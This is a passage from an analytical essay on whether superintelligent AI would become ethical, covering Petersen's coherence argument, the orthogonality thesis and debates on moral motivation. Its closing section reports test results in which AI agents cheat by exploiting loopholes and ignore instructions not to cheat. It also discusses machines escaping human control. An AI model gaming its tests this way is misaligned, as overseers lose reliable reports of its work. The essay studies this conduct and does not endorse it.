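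Petersen could reply that evolution has no intentions, so it isn't a predecessor with goals to respect. But parents do have intentions, and a couple might have a daughter because they want someone to inherit the farm. She can understand this completely and still become a dentist. If she gives their wishes some weight, it will probably be because she loves them or feels grateful, and a machine might feel neither love nor gratitude.

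Putting the designers in the thread at all is also a problem, because Bostrom distinguished threads by their final values, and causing something to exist is different from sharing its values. The designers and the machine belong to one thread only if the machine already has their final values, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. If causing the machine to exist were enough, the vengeful scientist would be its closest predecessor, and it would have more reason to act on her grudge than on the wishes of people who had never heard of it.

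### From future selves to other people

Petersen's argument belongs to a tradition of trying to base ethics on prudence. Thomas Nagel and Parfit tried to extend the concern people have for their own futures into concern for others. The standard objection is that people are compensated for sacrifices they make for their own futures, but not for those they make for others. If I spend a painful hour at the dentist, I later have healthy teeth, but if I give up my holiday to pay for a stranger's dentist, I get nothing back. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that common sense treats the distinction between individuals as real and fundamental, and he couldn't see how to prove that it shouldn't matter to a person's ultimate aims.

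The objection assumes there is a clear fact about which future person will be me. Petersen argues that this assumption is hard to maintain for software. Suppose the paperclip machine saves some steel tonight and tomorrow is running as two identical copies, one in Leeds and one in Osaka. Neither has a better claim to be the original, so it would be strange for the machine to save steel for one and not care about the other.

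This is a good argument for treating the copies alike, but a much weaker one about people. Even if there is no sharp line between the machine's copies and people, the two can still be very different, as noon and midnight are. The copies share the machine's program, memories and goal, while its designers may share none of these. The machine also has no need to care about its copies for their own sake. It wants them to have steel because they will make paperclips, and it would cut off the supply to any copy that started making something else.

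Petersen adds that while the machine is still working out its final goal, and people are perhaps still working out theirs, there may be no fact about whether they belong to the same thread. If there isn't, the machine isn't wrong to include people, but it isn't wrong to leave them out either.

Bostrom expected an agent to achieve coherence with its future selves by making sure that they wanted what it wanted. A shopkeeper who raises her son to want nothing but the shop makes his goals agree with hers, but she doesn't respect his wishes. Ethics would require her to give some weight to what he wants even if it differs from what she wants. An agent that wanted paperclips and applied Bostrom's policy to everyone would try to make other people want paperclips too, or get rid of those people.

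To cohere with its predecessors, the machine would have to adjust its own goal, since it can't change what its designers wanted. An agent has an obvious reason to influence its later selves, because they will decide whether it gets what it wants. It has no similar reason to defer to earlier ones. A man who wanted to drive trains when he was eight and is now a contented accountant hasn't made a mistake. If he can ignore his own childhood ambition, it is hard to see why coherence would stop the machine from ignoring what its designers wanted.

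### How much each goal counts

Almost any capable agent will take other people's goals into account as facts to plan around. A burglar needs to know whether the owners want to stay at home tonight, but he would plan around the opposite wish just as readily. If he gave their goals weight, he would sometimes do what they wanted even when it was worse for him. Petersen is right that a coherent picture of the world would include everyone's goals, but an agent could include them all as facts without giving any of them weight.

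Even a machine that gives everyone's goals some weight has to decide how much weight to give each. The table shows invented scores, out of 10, for how well three plans would satisfy the machine's original preference for big piles of clips, its designers' wishes and everyone else's. The last two columns give totals for two sets of weights, listed in that same order.

| Plan | Pile of clips | Designers | Everyone else | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 5, 1, 1 |
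|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn everything into clips | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Make clips that people can use | 3 | 9 | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| Stop making clips | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the machine makes useful clips. If its preference for big piles counts five times as much, it turns everything into clips. Two machines could therefore agree on every score in the table and still choose different plans, because they weight the scores differently. The machine that turns everything into clips has still considered people's wishes, since it gives them some weight.

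Giving each agent's goals equal weight brings back the problem of copies. If the machine makes ten billion copies of itself, agents that want paperclips will outnumber people. The machine could avoid this by counting all the copies as one, since they share a thread, but then a billion people who shared a final goal would also count as one. Choosing between these rules means deciding who matters and how much, which is already an ethical question.

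In his later paper, Petersen says more explicitly that the machine needs a good starting point, and he applies his idea of blending simple goals to moral values. Designers might give a machine an aversion to perceiving violence, along with many others that match people's moral judgements. The machine would then look for principles that made sense of them all, and might conclude that some acts of violence were justified. Moral philosophers use much the same method when they adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other. This proposal is more promising than the 2016 argument, but in making it Petersen gives up the idea that the machine would become ethical whatever its designers had put in.

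### Goals that may be too simple to need learning

Petersen recognises that the argument would not apply to a superintelligence whose goal was simple enough for its designers to specify completely, such as making copies of an exactly described piece of wire. He says we would still be in serious trouble if such a machine existed. He is inclined to doubt that one is possible, because an agent's goal may depend partly on the means it can use, in which case anything resourceful enough to be superintelligent would have a complex goal. But he does not rule it out.

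In a published reply, Totschnig argues that the exception is unnecessary because a change in scientific theory could unsettle the meaning of even an exact description. If he is right, every goal needs some interpretation, and Petersen's first step holds for all of them.

Some of Bostrom's examples are harder for this view than the paperclip example. One is a machine whose only goal is to keep calculating the decimal places of pi. A revolution in physics wouldn't change the digits of pi, and programming languages handle numbers well. The machine might still have to decide whether a digit counts if it loses the record of it. But it could decide that without caring about anyone, and it could use the whole Earth as computer hardware whichever way it decided. Bostrom thought that goals like this would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values, so the exception may cover the machines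 that are easiest to make.

Totschnig claims there are no exceptions, but he doesn't draw Petersen's ethical conclusion. Petersen expects a machine with an unclear goal to look to its designers' purposes, while Totschnig thinks nobody can predict how it would interpret the goal. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't keep a superintelligence under our control. On his view, a machine could still reinterpret its goal as something just as dangerous as maximising paperclips.

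### How doubts about the steps add up

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at about 30%. He finds each of his claims plausible but points out that they are much less likely to all be true. He would have given a higher figure before he read Bostrom's book.

A simple calculation, which is not Petersen's own, shows how quickly doubts accumulate. Suppose an argument needs five premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are true is then

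0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

His premises are not independent, however. For example, if machines don't have to learn their goals, there is less reason to think they will use coherence reasoning to learn them. Suppose each of five premises has an 80% chance of being true. If they were either all true or all false, the chance that all five were true would be 80%. If no two could be false at once, the five 20% chances of error would add up to 100%, so at least one premise would certainly be false. The chance that all five are true could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

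Petersen's 30% estimates only how likely ethical conduct is to come automatically, so the other 70% includes cases where designers work hard to make a machine friendly and succeed. The objections above suggest that 30% is too high, particularly the objection that a machine could understand its designers' goals without adopting them.

Petersen has since become more pessimistic. In 2020 he described the argument as "pretty cold" comfort, though the best he could come up with in response to Bostrom. In a later podcast interview, 92 Report's *Steve Petersen, From Improv to Philosophy of AI*, he said he had realised while writing his response that Bostrom had anticipated his objections. He now counts himself among the so-called doomers, who fear that companies will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it share human interests. His recent work on agency has made him a little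 more hopeful, though he admits this could be wishful thinking.

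## Whether greater intelligence would correct a bad but coherent goal

If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will see that making paperclips can't justify destroying a planet, because more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Petersen expected a superintelligence to become ethical in a less direct way, by working out what its vague goal meant.

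### Arguments for the thesis

Bostrom argues that searching for a good plan can serve any goal. An app that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route away from a bank robbery, and better maps improve both routes. He allows a few weak constraints on which goals a mind can have. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

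An opponent could say that intelligence brings beliefs and that some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, bring motives with them. Hume denied that beliefs alone can move anyone, but Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume. He describes three kinds of agent that would save the thesis even if Hume was wrong:

- It might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced.
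- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Its design might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom doesn't prove that any of these agents could exist, but someone who wants to refute the thesis has to rule out all three.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is false if taken literally. One exception is the goal of being much less efficient. A clever agent with this goal wouldn't stay clever, and it is hard to see how it would have become clever. An agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient has the same problem indirectly. Another exception comes from mathematical logic. A consistent reasoning system's Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that the system can't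 prove. If an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a cleverer being it could become, it therefore can't succeed by becoming that being. Armstrong also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up.

The goal of making paperclips is none of these. It doesn't mention the agent's intelligence, and it is short.

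Armstrong's most abstract argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, so the model doesn't show that real agents can have arbitrary goals. But suppose something like AIXI wanted paperclips and had to design a machine that could exist in our world and make them. If it succeeded, a real agent with that goal would be possible. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals the designer would fail, and so would a human society that spent a million years and huge resources on the project.

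That belief sounds extraordinary, but someone who thinks every real superintelligence would discover and obey morality already expects such projects to fail. The thought experiment therefore makes that view look odd without refuting it.

Armstrong also argues that a person with a gun to their head will put all their ingenuity into whatever the gunman wants, without becoming any less intelligent. He suggests building the roles of gunman and victim into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards a goal and a clever part that fears being erased if progress stops. The clever part aims only to survive, but the machine as a whole pursues the goal.

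If people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing but answer questions accurately, they could connect it to a machine of ordinary intelligence whose goal was to make paperclips. The machine would ask which of its options led to the most paperclips and take that one, so the pair would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Armstrong rejects the objection that a truly wise oracle would refuse to answer. Every superintelligence has to predict the results of actions in order to plan, he argues, and it would be strange if this skill vanished whenever someone wanted to use it for the wrong goal. The oracle argument is his best, because it doesn't require the superintelligent part to have a bad goal.

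### Possible combinations and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not how likely they are. Parents could raise a child to speak only Latin, for example, but nobody expects to meet one. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 ways of building a superintelligence would give it decent goals and one would make it a paperclip maximiser. The thesis would still be true, but the danger would be small unless someone chose that one way out of malice or by mistake.

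Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people might build. One is incompleteness, where no such superintelligence could have goals from certain large classes. The other is convergence, where all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds convergence very implausible because the designers could foresee it and do everything they could to prevent it. He also repeats an online commenter's joke about how strong a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

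*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong's wording invites a much bolder reading than his arguments support. "Extremely little constraint" on goals could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but it sounds more like a claim that intelligence is about equally likely to come with any goal. Armstrong argues for the modest claim by arguing against the view that convergence is unavoidable. Someone who thinks intelligent machines will usually turn out decent can accept all his arguments.

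The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as one sign of this. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Railton's view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but would still undermine the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. So the thesis alone isn't enough to judge how worried to be, and it doesn't favour pessimism about design either. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals may be logically possible but very hard to build, and this applies to goals that respect people as well as to bizarre ones.

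### If there are moral truths

Those who think that a superintelligence could not have a wicked goal usually rely on something like this argument:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move the agent to act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

Unlike constitutivism, this argument doesn't base morality on the nature of agency. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström calls the combination of its three premises the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't think anyone can dismiss it.

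In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which covers the first premise. About 41% favoured moral internalism, the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it, while 45% favoured the opposing view, externalism. If accepting realism and accepting internalism were independent, around 27% would hold both views (0.65 × 0.41). Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

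Even if the whole argument is sound, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. A superintelligence that discovered this would have a strong moral reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would devote almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and reserve the Milky Way for humans. An intelligence that corrected its goals might therefore still threaten humanity, even without making a moral mistake.

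Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström considers how a machine's goal might change over time and eventually settle. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the machine could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order holds, it could settle only on the morally correct one. Between these extremes, there might be, say, a dozen goals it could settle on. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposes, and would need to start the machine with a goal close to one of the better ones.

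### Knowing that something is wrong

The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that moral knowledge would motivate a machine. Suppose a woman says eating meat is wrong, then orders a steak without reluctance. Externalists can accept that she thinks it is wrong and doesn't care. Strong internalists say that if she has no motivation at all to avoid meat, she doesn't really think eating it is wrong. Many philosophers hold a weaker, conditional internalism, on which the judgement has to motivate her only if she is, for instance, psychologically normal or practically rational.

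Now suppose that the paperclip machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone without hesitation. The three views describe it differently:

| View | Does the machine sincerely judge that killing is wrong? | Is the scenario possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | It may | Yes |
| Conditional internalism | It may, if it doesn't meet the condition | Yes |
| Strong internalism | No | Yes |

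The last row is central to Dung's argument. Strong internalism ties moral judgement closely to motivation, but Dung takes it to be a claim about when we may describe someone as making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what learning ethics will cause. Similarly, the rule that bachelors are unmarried doesn't prevent a bachelor from marrying, but only means that we stop calling him a bachelor once he does. If the machine kills people without reluctance, the internalist will conclude that its remarks about killing weren't sincere moral judgements, which Dung says is no comfort.

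A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice, yet feel nothing when a moral conclusion applies to her own conduct. Strong internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they already have to say that she uses moral words without fully meaning them, or lacks some moral concepts. Dung argues that she doesn't lack intelligence.

A moral realist can answer that the machine has then failed to discover a moral truth. On this view, it knows which sentences people call true but hasn't grasped that someone's agony counts against torturing them, and a mind that misses something so important isn't fully intelligent. This reply has some force, because someone can know how experts use a word without understanding it. A student may learn to repeat that a proof is valid without seeing why. But the student will make mistakes when the problem changes, while the machine might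 predict exactly what a good person would say in every case, including new ones. If anything is still missing, it doesn't affect the machine's predictions or plans, which are what make it powerful.

The machine's motivation to do what it judges it ought to do would also have to be stronger than its desire to make paperclips. A smoker may sincerely judge that he ought to stop, feel some motivation to do so, and still light another cigarette.

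### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for thinking that AI might destroy humanity uses a term whose meaning changes partway through. A similar fault occurs in the argument that feathers are light, what is light isn't dark, and so feathers aren't dark. The two premises of the standard case are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

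According to Müller and Cannon, "intelligence" in the premise about losing control means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. They accept each premise in its own sense, but argue that the two then don't support the conclusion.

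Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual stories, this machine can work out that it could bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. An ordinary Go program doesn't take banks or power stations into account. If a machine can look far enough beyond the board to plan a robbery, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether winning matters. They compare it to a general, who has to notice when a battle is no longer worth fighting, rather than a foot soldier, who only looks for good ways to carry out an order.

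Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is extremely good at reaching its goals in the real world could escape human control whether or not it thought about ethics. He also suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any mental skill that wouldn't serve some goal.

Häggström also thinks the complaint about forbidden thoughts confuses considering a claim with accepting it. A superintelligence can consider whether killing all humans is bad without concluding that it is. It can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe this, because the claim is false. He says that to a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", so it will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad if the killing doesn't change the number of wins.

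This last step is unconvincing because the machine knows that people don't use "bad" in that way. Häggström gives a better answer by supposing that "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments". The machine can then agree that killing is bad and kill anyway, just as an atheist can know which foods are kosher and still eat bacon. Dung answers Müller and Cannon in much the same way. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning, so a paperclip maximiser could be the best moral philosopher in the world while pursuing only paperclips.

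Müller and Cannon can still point out that people sometimes change their ultimate goals after reflection. Dung replies that a machine's wish for paperclips might be more like hunger, which people don't reason themselves out of. A hunger striker decides not to eat but stays hungry. The comparison with hunger doesn't cover people who lose their faith or give up a lifelong ambition, and the self-directed paperclip machine seems more like them. Dung's other reply is more persuasive. Training may give a machine its final goals through a process that its own reasoning doesn't affect, in which case the human example isn't a good guide.

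Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular. He assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal such as maximising paperclips, which is what the Tall Order would rule out. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the orthogonality thesis is harder to defend for a mind that can question its goals. But they have shown only that this premise needs more support, not that it is false. They also grant that a purely instrumental machine could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

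### A machine blind to reasons

Some philosophers instead challenge the definition of intelligence. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that a machine isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do, however cleverly it pursues its ends. They are partly criticizing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to work out what people want and help them get it. Russell's machines would at least think about ends, but people often want things that aren't good. Wright and Sparks think a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are worth adopting.

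This is a demand for substantive rationality, and it is appealing as a proposal about what engineers should try to build. An assistant that could recognise that a request is pointless or cruel would be better than one that carried it out brilliantly.

Defining "intelligent" as "responsive to good reasons" does little to refute the orthogonality thesis. Under that definition, no intelligent machine would turn people into paperclips, but a machine that was superb at prediction and planning and unresponsive to good reasons would be just as dangerous, even if it didn't count as intelligent. That is why Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. Wright and Sparks would need to show that this skill can't exist without responsiveness to good reasons, which is close to what Railton suspects.

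### Cheating by current models

Current AI systems differ in both capability and conduct, so comparing them might seem to show whether greater intelligence corrects a bad goal. One test in the startup Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures how often AI agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

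The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but this doesn't show that intelligence improves conduct, because a cheating rate doesn't measure how capable a model is.

Even a clear link between capability and honesty would be hard to interpret, because companies train their models differently. Suppose a developer makes a model more capable and also adds training against cheating, and its cheating rate falls from 10% to 2%. The extra capability might have caused all of the improvement or none of it. It might even have made the model more inclined to cheat, with the new training more than offsetting that effect. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need models that differed in capability but had otherwise had the same training.

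Britain's AI Security Institute came closest to looking for a trend, in tests where models had to break into simulated computer systems while following certain rules. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The institute concluded that training details, including training meant to improve behaviour, substantially affect how much a model cheats.

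Its findings also bear on the gap between knowing and caring. In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) likewise describes agents that mention an instruction not to cheat and then ignore it. We would expect this from Dung's argument, though an internalist could say that the models were only producing the words. Some models may also have misunderstood the rules. When AISI asked models about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

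Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, behind four OpenAI models. On the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, it had the lowest rate at 11%, and the next best model scored 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. An instruction can change a model's conduct without making it more intelligent. One of the researchers behind CheatBench said that telling a model "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

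Cheating is a poor measure of final goals. A model that cheats may have no goal beyond passing the test, and a patient paperclip maximiser might never cheat while anyone was watching. No number of honest models could refute the thesis that a highly intelligent agent can have bad goals, because the thesis is only about what is possible. A highly intelligent model with bad goals would support it, but a moral realist could always say that the model wasn't yet intelligent enough to see its mistake.

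Dung finds more direct evidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. Developers can reward almost anything, and the system will usually get better at earning that reward, even if the goal is silly. Some programs have reached superhuman scores in video games by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by going in circles forever. In games, at least, skill and the rewarded goal seem to vary independently. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the broad abilities a superintelligence would need. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training copies of one model with the same methods and computing power, rewarding some for honest work and others for successful cheating, then comparing their abilities on a wide range of unrelated tasks. If the copies rewarded for cheating consistently did worse, Railton's suspicion would look much stronger.
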